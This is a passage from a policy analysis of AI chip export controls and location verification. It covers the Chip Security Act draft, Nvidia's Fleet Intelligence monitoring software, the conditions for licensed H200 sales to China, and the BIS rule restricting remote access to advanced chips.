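These options differ a lot in strength. A certificate comes from the company that holds the chips, so it is only as reliable as Commerce's checks on it. Rehman points out that the bill requires only one method and lets Commerce choose which, so it could lead to frequent timing checks or to little more than a yearly letter.

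The July draft called for "location verification" in general. The committee's text has the more modest aim of detecting chips that have gone to a destination of concern.

### Deadlines and reports

The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the checks. The July draft extended this to one year, which the committee kept. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the checks might not start until December 2027.

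Under the draft, Commerce would use the same year to study stronger mechanisms and report to Congress. It could then take two more years, until December 2029, to require any it chose. It would also review new mechanisms annually for several years and could recommend looser export controls for chips that had them.

Rehman considers these deadlines far too long and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster. Some of the delay seems reasonable, since almost all published timing tests have used ordinary internet machines. But audits need no new technology, and Commerce could probably begin them within months.

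The study would examine each mechanism's cost, its effect on the chip's performance and any new vulnerabilities it creates. Commerce would also have to estimate how much a smuggler would need to spend to defeat the mechanism on a large scale. That estimate would be one of the most useful results, because researchers have so far rated these methods mostly by judgement.

Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would have to report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been the target of tampering, including any attempt to spoof the location check. The draft does not require these companies to look for such information, so an exporter that never asks may have little to report, although the location checks would give it more information.

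The draft would also allow Commerce to keep a register of covered chips, with the location and current user of each, but would not require it to. Commerce could demand these details only from people who have a licence or authorisation, and a second-hand buyer in Thailand might have neither.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia began with optional software. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that by December 2025 the company had privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's location from signal delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The wider product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

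The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. An operator can see which GPUs are busy, overheating or faulty, how much power they use and where they are. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can examine it. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the service is free for owners and renters of data-centre GPUs.

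An honest operator might well want the monitoring software, since an idle or overheating GPU wastes money, but a smuggler would not install it. For this reason, Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the optional version was unlikely to do much against smuggling.

In early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says it was unclear whether the requirement would also apply to existing partners.

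On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia went further and announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. The software would confirm which chips they had and where, for audits by BIS. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery, and said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

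That many chips would fill one very large cluster. By comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. It is also unclear how many of the 100,000 GPUs are outside the United States, let alone in the places where diversion is most likely.

Nvidia has left out much of what outsiders need to judge the requirement. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for companies that don't comply. News coverage of the announcement gives no error rate for the location checks and mentions no outside test.

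"Location" may mean either a site the operator reports or one Nvidia estimates by timing signals to its own servers. According to Exame, the technical documentation describes grouping machines by physical site or cloud environment. A site name typed in by the operator shows only where the operator claims the GPUs are, while signal timing would give Nvidia at least some independent evidence. Until Nvidia explains which method applies to which chips, the 100,000 figure is better read as the number of GPUs in an inventory than as the number with a verified location.

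BIS also has good reason to look at the data itself. Some weeks before the Senate hearing, Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". At the hearing, he told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect its shipments. The two statements may concern different machines, but together they make Nvidia's assurance hard to rely on.

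### Selling H200s to China

The United States now allows some advanced chips into China if the exporter gets a licence. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped refusing most applications to send Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there and began judging each application on its merits. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions.

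The chip must score below 21,000 TPP, and a separate limit applies to how fast it can exchange data with its memory. An H200 scores about 16,000, while the newer B200 scores about 36,000.

The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. For any given chip, the total computing power sent to China and Macau can be no more than half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, up to 200,000 could go to China and Macau, and the limit would rise with American sales.

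Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance through testing in the United States. The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses itself, and it must not have a financial stake in any of the companies involved. The policy doesn't cover chips already abroad, so a reseller in Malaysia could not use it to send its H200s to Shanghai.

Other conditions concern the buyer. Military users and companies on certain restricted lists may not have the chips or use them over a network. The exporter has to describe how the buyer checks its customers and protects its building. The exporter must also list any customers renting the chips remotely who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is based there.

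None of the conditions requires location verification. The laboratory checks that the chip is no faster than the licence allows, but its work ends before the chip leaves the country. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the exporter's statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Inside China, those methods will probably depend heavily on the cooperation of the buyer and the Chinese government.

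These sales also make location checks harder to interpret. An official who found an H200 in Shanghai in 2025 could be fairly sure that something was wrong. Now the official would have to check the chip's identifier against a list of licensed chips. BIS could start that list by requiring exporters to report the identifier of every licensed chip.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

In November 2026 BIS turned to the Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. It wanted to stop them getting round the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The full rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order now uses for AI.)

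The threshold described earlier, about 750 H100s' worth of computing power for companies based in China or certain other countries, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier who knows that a data centre will exceed it needs a licence before sending the chips. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator may need the licence instead. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to get one, or they risk losing access to future exports.

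BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers, according to National Law Review. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Katten adds that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for a restricted company, so that company should not be able to avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary if the supplier or data centre looks closely enough.

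Nvidia had tried a much looser limit earlier that month. It told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator with 10,000 H100s could then rent 4,900 of them to a single Chinese company, more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence.

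The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers these less of a security threat. But a customer can use the same chips to run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day, and the data centre may have to take the customer's word for which it is doing.

The rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if someone reports on the chips. Katten says the recipient must report, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says whoever exports or transfers the chips must do so. Commerce also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten the controls on what they can buy.

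BIS may not have the power to do all this. It had advised cloud companies that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because nothing was shipped to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A company that lost customers could cite both facts in a legal challenge. Nvidia says it supports legislation to settle the question. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

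### What happens after a failed check

People arguing about chip tracking often mix up four designs. The table separates them by what happens to an owner whose chips don't report or report from the wrong place.

| Design | Consequence for the owner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | None, because the owner can leave the scheme | Fleet Intelligence when Nvidia released it |
| Mandatory reporting | Questions, an inspection or a legal penalty | The checks in the Chip Security Act |
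| Loss of future supply | No more chips, though the existing ones keep working | Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed |
| Self-disabling chip | The chip slows down or stops | Region locks, which none of these measures requires |

Nvidia makes reporting mandatory for foreign neoclouds. This could threaten their future supply if Nvidia refused to sell to companies that won't install the software, but it hasn't announced that it would.

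The designs also differ in how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a construction crew cuts the cable to a data centre in Penang, and 5,000 chips stop responding to the landmark server. Under a reporting rule, the operator gets an email and explains what happened. If the operator's next order depends on a clean record, the explanation is more urgent. If the chips need a successful check to keep running, the whole data centre may shut down.

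However, only a chip that can disable itself could be stopped from working once it is in Shenzhen. Through reporting, the authorities learn that a chip is missing, and a supply ban may punish the company that lost it, but the new owner can keep using it. People keep proposing self-disabling chips for this reason, even though the bill's sponsors have disowned the idea.

### Whether the tracking would work at all

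The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's position. He said that when Nvidia's representatives discussed the technical questions with him, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself.

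Nvidia's announcement two weeks later is better evidence, because the company would be unlikely to make foreign customers use a location tool for government audits if it thought such a tool was infeasible. "Untested" is still a fair description, at least of what Nvidia has made public. The bill also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. If timing did not work in some places, Commerce could send auditors there.

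### Back doors and off switches

China's cyberspace regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could be back doors that give the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia denies it. TRT World cites security specialists who believe location verification needn't compromise a chip or its customers' secrets.

The regulator's worry has some basis, because Fleet Intelligence adds a program that sends information out of the data centre, and any such program can have flaws. The program's code is published, which makes a deliberate back door harder to hide in it, but customers can't examine Nvidia's cloud service in the same way. A customer who refuses all outside connections would have to rely on inspections, which the bill allows.

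The regulator may also have other motives. A feature that helps the United States catch smugglers is against China's interests even if it is perfectly secure, and doubts about American chips help Chinese manufacturers. An outside security review could answer the technical part of the question for everyone else, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Beijing.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can't switch off a GPU or change how it works, according to Jacobs. Exame reports that Nvidia also denies building any remote shutdown mechanism or physical tracker into its chips. Buyers are right to ask about such controls, because DMG MORI and other toolmakers sell machines that lock when someone moves them. But on the available evidence, Nvidia's software only reads data.

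The July 2025 draft addresses the same fear with a clause under which nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or anything else that may hinder the chip's functions or weaken its security. The clause also covers location checks built into the hardware.

This is less protection than it seems, because a law that doesn't direct Commerce to require an off switch doesn't forbid one either, and BIS might try to impose one under its existing powers. The drafters had considered the idea. An earlier version of the bill would have had Commerce study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips, though the July draft appears to delete that provision. Congress could reassure foreign buyers by replacing the clause with a plain prohibition.

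### Lost sales

Foreign buyers who dislike American monitoring could buy fewer American chips. The risk is greatest in China, where the government might stop companies from buying. TRT World reports that when President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, analysts doubted that Beijing would let companies buy the chips while it was examining them so closely. But the January conditions for H200 sales do not include location tracking, so China is reacting to a feature that those buyers would not have to accept.

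The bill's sponsors argue that tracking could increase sales. According to the July draft, if checks help detect smuggling, the United States can allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur might accept a timing check if it could then buy chips without a licence.

Under the November rule, exemptions in Malaysia depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a Malaysian company that can prove the location of every chip still needs a licence. The sponsors' argument would be much stronger if BIS linked exemptions to proof of location.

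The drafters did plan for foreign competition. Commerce would compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. If necessary, it could extend American controls to foreign chips made with American technology. If that failed and enough foreign chips were on the market to undermine the law, Commerce could waive the law's requirements after telling Congress.

Neither side has published a convincing estimate of how many sales chip makers would lose. Some of the lost sales would be to smugglers. Other buyers have few alternatives while Nvidia and AMD dominate the market, though this will change if Chinese chips improve.

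### The work for lawful buyers

The new duties fall mostly on non-American companies. Suppose two cloud companies rent out Nvidia chips in Johor, one Malaysian and the other a subsidiary of an American firm. The Malaysian company needs export licences, has to install Fleet Intelligence if it is a neocloud, and can expect visits from Nvidia. The American subsidiary can avoid the licences by filing regular reports, and under the draft Chip Security Act it could certify its own chips.

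The authorities can more easily punish a false report from a company with American headquarters, which is a reasonable basis for treating the two companies differently. But a company based in the United States can still be dishonest. Alan Hao Hsu, for example, bought smuggled chips through a company in the Houston area. Random checks on American subsidiaries would be a cheap way to make the system fairer and harder to cheat.

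Fleet Intelligence is free to customers, but it gives Nvidia a lot of information, including how heavily a cloud company uses its GPUs. That could help Nvidia set prices or decide who gets scarce chips. An export audit doesn't need usage data. A version that sent only each chip's identity and location would be easier to defend, and BIS could ask Nvidia to offer one.

### Getting round the requirements

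Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds, so other companies can avoid it. Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly claimed that the servers were for its own use. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS found that some restricted chips reached China through research initiatives and shell companies. These buyers don't necessarily rent out computing power, and Nvidia's announcement didn't mention them.

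Even a neocloud could install the agent on some of its servers and leave the rest in boxes. Nvidia would need to compare the GPUs that report with the ones it sold, which is difficult when the servers have passed through several resellers. But Nvidia knows which chips it made, so it could give BIS a list of those that have never reported.

The Chip Security Act would cover more buyers, but Rehman worries about the word "periodic" in its description of audits. If a company knows that an auditor comes every June, it can borrow chips or move them back in May. Commerce could prevent this by making visits random or giving very short notice, which the quoted text neither forbids nor requires.
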